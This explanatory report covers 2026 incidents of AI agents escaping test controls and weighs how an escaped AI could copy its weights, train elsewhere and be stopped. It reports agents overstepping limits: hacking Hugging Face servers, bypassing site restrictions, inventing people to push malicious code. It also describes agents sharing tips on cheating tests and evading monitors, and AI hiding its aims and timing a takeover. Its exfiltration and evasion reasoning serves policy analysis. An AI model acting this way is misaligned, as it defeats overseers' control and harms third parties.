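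In late August, researchers outside OpenAI found another message board, on a largely abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had used it for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were working on a web research test with supposedly controlled internet access. OpenAI told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so didn't belong in its report on that incident. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Companies' disclosures therefore probably don't cover every incident.

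The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public project. The programmer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

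Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs without the mistake.

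Claude had also broken into real systems during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta later disclosed a similar accident, according to Scientific American.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required payment or a password-like code. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Because the restriction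 covers evaluations, it doesn't disconnect the company's research from the internet.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. In his view, the cases were alike in that nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. An air gap would have prevented all of the incidents, but good monitoring might have stopped most of them at a far lower cost.

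### Whether the agents went rogue

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thinks headlines were wrong to call OpenAI's agents "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, the agent cheated on a test rather than rebelled.

Woodward was speaking in July, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. His description doesn't fully cover the details OpenAI published in August, which showed that some agents had drifted from their own problems to whatever seemed useful to the group. But even those agents had started out trying to pass a test. AISI likewise concluded that its agents had acted to finish the exercise. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude kept working on the exercise it had been given, except when it tried to call the exercise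 off, as it sometimes did.

AISI couldn't tell to what extent the agents thought everything was a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but still attacked.

Woodward's point is fair, but it gives little assurance that self-improvement would stay contained. An agent told to improve a model's scores could go looking for extra chips for the same reason that these agents went looking for answers.

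None of the incidents was self-improvement, because no agent trained a successor or changed its own weights. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attempt to copy the model off the company's machines. The message boards let new agents start from what earlier ones had discovered, so the group became more capable without any training. But these gains were in the notes, and OpenAI erased the first set of notes by rebuilding a server. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden communication had both become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the model, which suggests that the company's scoring had rewarded them.

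### Getting a model out

A copy of the weights would be far more useful to an escaping AI than a page of notes. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up two bytes, the file is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. How long it takes to send depends on the connection's speed.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send the file |
|---|---|
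| 400 Gbit/s, between data centres | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | About 4.4 hours |
| 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed | About 3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s, as a deliberate cap | About 18½ days |
| 1 Mbit/s, as a deliberate cap | About 6 months |

OpenAI took 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, to raise the alarm about agents that had regained internet access. In that time, an AI that had got hold of the weights could have sent them out about 60 times at 1 Gbit/s. At 10 Mbit/s, it would not have finished a single copy. This is a strong argument for capping traffic from the machines that store the weights, even if the rest of the company stays online. An AI could still have got a copy out in time under that cap by rounding each number to half a byte, which would make the file a quarter of the size but usually reduce the model's quality.

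The copy would then need somewhere to run. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to hold two terabytes. In practice, the copy would need four servers with eight chips each. The rounded version would fit on one such server. Neither version would fit on a home computer, but thousands of companies own enough hardware to run either.

### Training over the open internet

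Running the copy wouldn't improve it. To train a successor in the usual way, the escaped AI would need many chips that exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its training took about 235,000 updates, and each would take roughly eight days to transfer at 60 Mbit/s, so the whole run would take 5,000 years.

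*DiLoCo*, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Every participant has a complete copy of the model and trains it alone on a different part of the data. After a fixed number of steps, they combine their results:

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

Here θ is the model they all started from, θᵣ is participant r's version after training alone, and α sets how far to move. If α is 1, the new model is the average of everyone's versions. Participants can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, but would still leave ten years of data transfer for DeepSeek V3.

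They can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divides the changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants save most of what they leave out and add it to the next round. At 60 Mbit/s, uploading the full set of changes for this 72-billion-parameter model would take nearly 11 hours, while the compressed set takes less than five minutes.

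As of March 2026, *Covenant-72B* was the largest training run done over the internet. The table compares it with two earlier internet runs and with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads. The number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

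| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could contribute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | Meta only | 65.6 |

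Covenant-72B was trained by strangers who could join and leave as they liked, and it roughly matched a three-year-old model trained in a data centre. Nobody had to trust the participants, because an automatic check tested whether each contribution made the model better at predicting text. An AI using other people's computers would need a similar check.

But these weren't small machines. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, more than running the model does. For a trillion-parameter model, each participant would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Other methods split the model between machines, but the largest such run in Epoch AI's 2025 survey trained a model with only about 8 billion parameters.

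Adding participants also makes the training less efficient. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a run with one participant.

Epoch AI expects connection speed to matter less than the number of chips. In late 2025, the biggest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary ones. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading companies' runs. They would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubts. The largest active network it found could perform 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸, using computers that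 volunteers lent to biologists. The next table shows how long each would need for a training run the size of GPT-4's if it could use all its chips efficiently.

| Computers | Time for 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| Largest internet training network in late 2025 | About 8½ months |
| Folding@home at its peak | About 3 months |
| All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | About 8 hours |

Epoch AI's most generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose owners have spent about $30 billion on equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data centre big enough for a leading training run. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold but is unlikely to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

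A company's self-improving AI could be spread across distant sites and still run only on the company's machines, because training in several places doesn't require outsiders' computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes community projects, which have no central point of control, from large companies that link their own clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread one training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

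Scattered computers are much better suited to some kinds of improvement than to a big training run. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and send back only the results. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. AI researchers can also share their findings as text. If each of the 70,000 messages on the OpenAI agents' board had been a thousand words long, a home connection could have uploaded all of them in about a minute. Scattered copies could run thousands of small experiments and exchange what they learned, but they would have trouble running the large tests that show whether an idea works at full size.

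### Paying for somewhere to run

An escaped AI would also have to compete for chips with everyone else who wants them. At $2 an hour each, renting 32 H100s costs about $560,000 a year, and renting 8,000, about as many as MiniMax's research budget would cover, costs $140 million. The AI could try to earn the money, but its main competitor would be the company it had escaped from, which sells the same model or a better one and doesn't have to hide its identity. Such competition pushes prices down towards the cost of the chips, leaving little to spend on research.

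The escaped AI would start level with the company's own AI and then fall behind. If it had 8,000 chips against the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, and progress rose with the square root of research output, the company would advance about ten times as fast. This is reassuring only while the company keeps improving its own AI, because the escaped copy would no longer fall behind if the company stopped.

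As chips become more plentiful, a small share of them becomes cheaper and less conspicuous. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world in late 2025, so 8,000 would be about one in every 2,000, and many chips sit idle for long periods. But companies are buying the chips because they have uses for them, and an AI with little money would get the hours that nobody else wanted.

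The AI could also use a smaller model. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes if each parameter is rounded to half a byte, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. An escaped AI could spread copies of such a model very widely, but judging by 2025, the copies would be up to a year behind the leading models.

An escaped AI could use stolen computers for free. OpenAI's agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers within days, so an AI could plausibly take over a few dozen chips in other people's data centres. Taking thousands unnoticed would be much harder, since heavy use slows down the owners' own work and raises their electricity bills. Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in on 16 July, less than a week after it began. Some people might also host an escaped AI willingly, for profit or because they wanted one of their own. Nobody would then be trying to take the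 hardware back, though the hosts might expect to choose what the AI worked on.

All of these obstacles shrink if Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI. The weights would be small enough to send in minutes, almost any computer could hold them, and the AI could earn enough from one ordinary job to rent its hardware. For language models, they are serious obstacles to self-improvement outside the large companies.

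They also give an AI a reason to stay where it is. Thirty-two H100s are fewer than one in 25,000 of OpenAI's research chips, and the company already pays for them. In July, agents that were supposed to be working on separate tests pooled their computing power at OpenAI's expense. An AI that did the same with its makers' research chips could improve itself without renting or stealing any machines, and it would be out of its makers' control even while running on their chips.

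## What people could do to stop it in each place

To stop AI from improving itself, somebody has to notice what is happening, somebody with authority must decide what to do, and somebody must carry out the decision. Switching a computer off takes seconds wherever it is, but noticing and deciding can take much longer, and the AI keeps improving in the meantime.

| | Known data centre | Small hidden machine | Copies spread over the internet |
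|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 946 megawatts for the largest | About 20 kilowatts for 16 H100s, under 1 kilowatt for a desktop computer | Spread over many owners' bills |
| Who could notice | Company staff and any outside auditors | The team itself, or a cloud company that rents it chips | Owners of the computers, and security companies |
| Who could order a stop | The company's managers, or a government with the legal power | The team, or police with a legal reason | Each owner or government, for its own computers only |
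| What they would do | Stop the programs, disconnect the network or cut the power | Unplug the machine | Delete the copies and fix the weaknesses that let them in |
| Likely time after someone notices | Minutes to weeks | Hours, if they know the address | Days to years, with no certainty of finding every copy |

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the computers at Colossus 2, then the largest AI data centre in operation, used 946 megawatts, about as much electricity as 790,000 average American homes. Sixteen H100s, including their servers and cooling, use about as much as 17 homes, and a desktop computer uses less than an electric kettle.

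Electricity use can show where a large data centre is, but a cluster answering customers' questions can look much the same from outside as one training a superintelligence.

### A known data centre

The company's own staff are most likely to notice. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI took 11 days to raise the alarm and the UK AI Security Institute took three, but the institute then stopped all its agents within an hour. Outsiders would usually find out later, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. CSET also thinks new data on AI research may not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because experts who disagree about how research works would interpret the data differently.

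Managers could start by cancelling the AI's passwords and stopping its programs. If AI systems had taken control of the software that runs the cluster, as OpenAI's agents did with one research cluster in July, these commands might not work. Somebody at the site would then have to disconnect the network cables and the power, including the backup batteries and generators. If the company ran the AI at several sites, staff would have to do this at all of them at about the same time, since a fast connection can carry a copy of the model between them in under a minute.

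A false alarm would be expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, switching off the roughly 870,000 chips that OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025 would waste about $42 million a day. If only one alarm in fifty was real and each took a day to investigate, the company would lose about $2 billion of chip time for every real case. Stopping only the suspicious experiments would cost far less, but the company would have to identify them.

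A government might have no legal way to order a shutdown. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel says that Britain has no power to "pull the plug" on a dangerous data centre. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or only the AI systems in it, during an emergency. Sobel wants the powers to cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligence in British data centres. He would let ministers act before anything went wrong if there was enough evidence that it would.

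The British government rejected the proposal in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model was still available elsewhere or others were developing similar ones. This is a good argument about a model that anyone can download, but it is weaker if the dangerous AI exists only in one company's data centres, because shutting those down would stop it, at least until somebody else built another. Even then, a British switch would help only if the data centres were in Britain, and most of the largest AI clusters are in other countries.

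In October the government proposed a different amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Sobel's powers, by contrast, could end an incident still under way.

The United States has more of the data centres but isn't well prepared either. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the government lacks the institutions to track AI's progress towards fully automating research, or to coordinate a response. California and New York have laws that cover AI used inside companies, but neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make companies report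 critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI raised the alarm, the government might still not have heard about the agents until two weeks after they got back online.

### A small hidden machine

A small team could keep 16 H100s in an ordinary commercial building without the electricity company noticing anything unusual. The people most likely to know about the machine are its users, who could unplug it at any moment but would first have to realise it was dangerous. Byrnes thinks the researchers working towards the new kind of AI he describes are mostly sincere in presenting their work as safe, but mistaken.

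One worried team member might be enough to stop the self-improvement. If each person in a team of 15 independently had a 5 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one of them did. A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen legal protection for people who report dangers to public safety or national security, but it would mainly help if someone on the team saw the danger in time.

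Renting chips would make the team easier to find. The cloud company would know who was paying and could switch the machines off within minutes. But thousands of customers rent a few dozen chips for harmless reasons, and cloud companies don't normally check what their customers run.

Without a tip, investigators would have to search through every group capable of building a superintelligence. If they had a list of 20,000 such groups and could check 100 a week, the search would take nearly four years. If a takeoff lasted two weeks, as in the basement scenario that Greenblatt considered, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of checking the right group in time. They would also need a legal reason to seize the computer, and training an AI on your own machine is legal in most places.

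Taking the machine wouldn't necessarily end the danger. The researchers might have backups, and if they had published their method, others could use it.

### Copies spread over the internet

The owners of affected computers might notice unusual traffic or high electricity bills without knowing that an AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to work out who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that blamed a foreign country by mistake could start a conflict while copies of the AI kept spreading.

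Nobody has authority over every computer on the internet, so thousands of owners would have to remove the copies from their own machines. Whether they succeeded would depend on how fast the AI could spread. In a simple model,

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + g) × (1 − r)

where g is the number of new copies that each copy makes in a day, and r is the share of all copies that people then delete. The number falls only if r is greater than g/(1 + g). If every copy makes one more each day, people have to delete more than half of them daily. If they manage 90 per cent, 1,000 copies fall to 8 after three days and probably to none after five or six. But somebody could restart the whole process from one backup on a disconnected disk.

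Each copy of today's largest models needs several servers, so these models would spread slowly and mostly to data centres, whose owners have security staff and can shut down individual servers. A model small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card could run undetected on millions of home computers, whose owners might not know how to find it.

### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three responses to the most extreme case, an AI that is spreading around the world, threatens human survival and can keep running without people to maintain its machines. It considers only options that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, which rules out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre.

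| Option | What people would do | Cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics | Wrecked power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings protect the computers inside |
| Internet shutdown | Disable the systems that direct internet traffic, or cut the connections | Severe disruption to finance, infrastructure and public safety | Data can take other routes, and the copies would survive |
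| AI tools | Release software that competes with the rogue AI or deletes it | The tools could get out of control | Nobody knows whether they would win |

A nuclear explosion at an altitude of less than 100 kilometres can produce an electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre below it. This would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are especially well shielded.

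Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably see this as an attack and might retaliate. Even if they didn't, people could lose the electricity and computers they needed to fight the AI, while the AI restored itself from backups.

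The easiest way to disrupt the internet might be to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 stopped working, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as the temporary copies of the information on other computers expired. People would then find the internet very hard to use, but an AI could save the numerical addresses and do without the names.

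The United States could instead try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic to one another. It would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Governments could also cut physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still carry some.

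Slower connections could stop copies of an AI from training a large model together, but would hardly affect short text messages between them. Shutting down the internet in any way would also leave the existing copies running, and people would have to track them down without it.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though they remain highly speculative. One kind would multiply across the internet and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This second kind would have an important advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal or scrounge its hardware. But a tool with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might be just as hard to control.

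Vermeer concludes that no existing technical option is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing this situation is therefore extremely important. He also recommends planning with other countries in advance so that many local responses could happen quickly. His pessimism applies much less to an AI with a few copies in identifiable data centres. In such cases, he suggests that authorities might cut the power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse.

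### An AI that hides its aims

A shutdown switch is useful only if somebody sees a reason to use it. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky argued that a capable AI would hide its aims while its makers were still giving it more computing power, so they might never see a reason to shut it down.

Yudkowsky thought the AI would probably go through an earlier stage in which it had worked out that taking control would help it achieve its goals, but hadn't yet realised that it should hide this. Its makers might see it planning openly, train it to stop, and find an excuse to carry on with the project. Later the AI would understand how people reacted to its behaviour and would stop planning openly. The makers might then conclude that their latest safety training had worked.

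From then on, the AI would benefit from waiting, because each upgrade would make it more capable and less likely to fail. Tallinn suggested that it would prioritize its probability of winning over speed. Yudkowsky agreed that it might wait while its chance of success rose from 90 per cent to 99 and higher, and added that to people, nothing would seem to be happening.

The AI might never need to leave the data centre. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which its makers gave it as much computing power as they could afford, let it experiment on itself and connected it to laboratory equipment when it asked. It could then go straight from hiding to taking over. Guarding the internet connection wouldn't prevent this, and an air gap would help only if people also controlled what came in and out by hand.

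Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might try to escape early and get caught, for instance if it expected its makers to erase it and replace it with a system it couldn't bargain with. Suppose an attempt to take over would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and 21 per cent next week. If the company has a 2 per cent chance of replacing the AI during the week, waiting gives the AI a 20.6 per cent chance of success, so it is better off waiting. If the chance of replacement is 8 per cent, the weekly average for a company that replaces its models every three months, waiting gives it only 19.3 per cent. It is then better off trying now, even though the attempt has an 80 per cent chance of failing.

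AI companies often replace their models, which gives good reason to hope that an AI would hurry to act before it was replaced and so give people an early warning. But an AI that expected its successor to have similar goals would have less reason to hurry. Yudkowsky thought it unwise to count on an AI being clever enough to escape but too foolish to stay hidden afterwards.

He also doubted that catching one would change much. Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans by then, and he thought American institutions had hardly changed in response.

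The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. OpenAI's agents left plenty of evidence, including messages on public websites, but the company missed the first signs, much as Yudkowsky had feared. Fist and colleagues cite a report that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment, although it is unclear where the instructions were and what they contained. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases had caused no known harm.

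OpenAI paused some of its training after the summer's incident, so a warning can lead a company to act, at least for a while. However, the agents in that incident seem to have been trying to do well on tests, and nobody has shown that they were waiting for a chance to take over. People also learn only about the AI systems that fail to hide, so they can't tell from the number caught how many went undetected.

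A more practical reply to Yudkowsky is to set limits that don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A company could commit to pausing before every tenfold increase in computing power, however well the AI was behaving. The AI might still deceive its testers during the pause, but it couldn't get more hardware just by seeming harmless. Most proposed rules would put such limits on data centres or chips.

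### Rules for large data centres

Anyone who expects self-improvement to happen inside AI companies has good reason to favour closer supervision of their data centres. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper that recommends this. More than 20 researchers wrote it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) says they wrote in a personal capacity.

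AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to the paper. It recommends that governments place auditors inside the leading companies. It also recommends that the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and whether AI makes important decisions about the research.

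The paper also recommends ways to restrain an intelligence explosion. Governments could require AI research to take place on secure, isolated networks, limit how fast AI's abilities grow, and make sure that someone can shut down risky experiments. Countries could agree to slow down together if necessary. Olson notes that the paper considers an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

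Auditors would help outsiders notice self-improvement sooner, and a shutdown plan would let a decision to stop it take effect faster. An air gap would make it harder for copies to spread. A speed limit could give people more time to act, but an AI that was hiding its abilities might do badly on tests on purpose, making progress look slower than it was. A limit on the number of chips would be harder to evade this way.

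Fist and colleagues propose a narrower approach, partly in response to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately "pace" automated AI research. Under Fist and colleagues' proposal, officials would first specify which research activities were likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from those activities to safety research or useful products. AI might still progress much faster than it does today.

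The plan would need officials who understand the research. Fist and colleagues recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, which is about what it would cost to idle OpenAI's research chips for two days. They also want the center to post staff inside the companies.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes a software intelligence explosion as harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. Governments can watch a factory being built over several years and block deliveries of equipment. If companies only need better software, they can use chips they already own, and most of the evidence of what is happening stays inside the company. Auditors and records of chip use therefore matter much more than controls on new chips.

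### How rivals could check on each other

Anthropic has said it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It has also said training runs are easy to conceal. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a company could do forbidden research in a known one and claim to be serving customers.

Inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the electricity used by the computers at Colossus 2 might still miss a serious research project. The remaining one per cent is about 9.5 megawatts, enough to run roughly 7,500 H100 chips. MiniMax's whole research budget would have rented about 8,000.

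Inspectors would have to check what the chips were calculating, but companies and countries would want to protect their secrets. Fist and colleagues recommend that a government and industry consortium develop the technology, with test hardware, prizes and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. They also want intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation.

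*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a RAND strategy that would likewise have the United States pay for verification technology, a better view of who has computing power, and emergency plans before anyone knows which of them it will need. Clark also co-wrote the September paper. These tools take time to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could have none ready when it came.

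On 30 November 2026, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to begin by agreeing that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The principle of human control would apply to an AI on any number of chips, but governments would still need a way to detect violations.

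### A limit of 16 chips

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility, under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. Countries would have 120 days to find and count these chips and move them to the facilities.

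People could keep smaller sets of chips elsewhere, but couldn't link them together, move them around to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. An international body would have to approve chip transfers in advance. The draft cites the 1991 nuclear arms control treaty START I as a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their declared strategic weapons were.

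Such a low limit would make it hard to hide enough chips to train a language model. Somebody who wanted 8,000 H100s and kept them in sets of 16 would need 500 hiding places. If inspectors had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding none would be less than 1 per cent. The owner would also have to connect the sites over the internet, which would slow training down and might attract attention.

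But 16 chips would be enough for the AI that Byrnes expects. At the speeds used earlier for his estimates, they could finish one of its training runs in about five weeks, while a run the size of GPT-4's would take them 99 years. A limit that works against large training runs could therefore be almost useless against the AI Byrnes expects.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. If the computing power needed for GPT-4's abilities fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years 16 H100s could train a model as good as GPT-4 in about five months. GPT-4 is far from superintelligence, but the same trend would apply to more capable models. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit, restrict research on algorithms, or solve the safety problems before the limit stopped working.

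The treaty would also have to take effect before a fast takeoff began. In the simplified version of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI goes from matching the best human AI researcher to superintelligence in about five and a half months. Moving the chips would take four of those months, even if every country signed on the first day.

### Rules if a small machine is enough

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects none of these rules to achieve much once tens of thousands of groups can train his new kind of AI. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run.

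Stopping the research before that point would be no easier. Byrnes thinks it is a waste of time to discuss regulating people who experiment with small models and publish their results, even if regulation would be a good idea, because governments are so unlikely to do it. He supports telling more people about the dangers of AI that isn't based on language models, mostly because this could encourage safety research, and partly because it might cause a small delay.

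Even on Byrnes's view, rules for data centres could still matter if language models discovered the new algorithm inside an AI company. Auditors might hear about it early, and the company might keep it secret long enough to run some safety tests. Both would have to act quickly, because the algorithm would probably be a much smaller file than a model's weights, and one employee could carry it out on a memory stick.

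If progress is spread across many organisations, as Hanson expects, governments would gain more from limiting the damage when something goes wrong than from watching or shutting down any one place. Fist and colleagues recommend spending more on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. These defences would help whether an attack came from an AI in a well-known data centre, an AI on a desktop computer, or a person using an ordinary chatbot.
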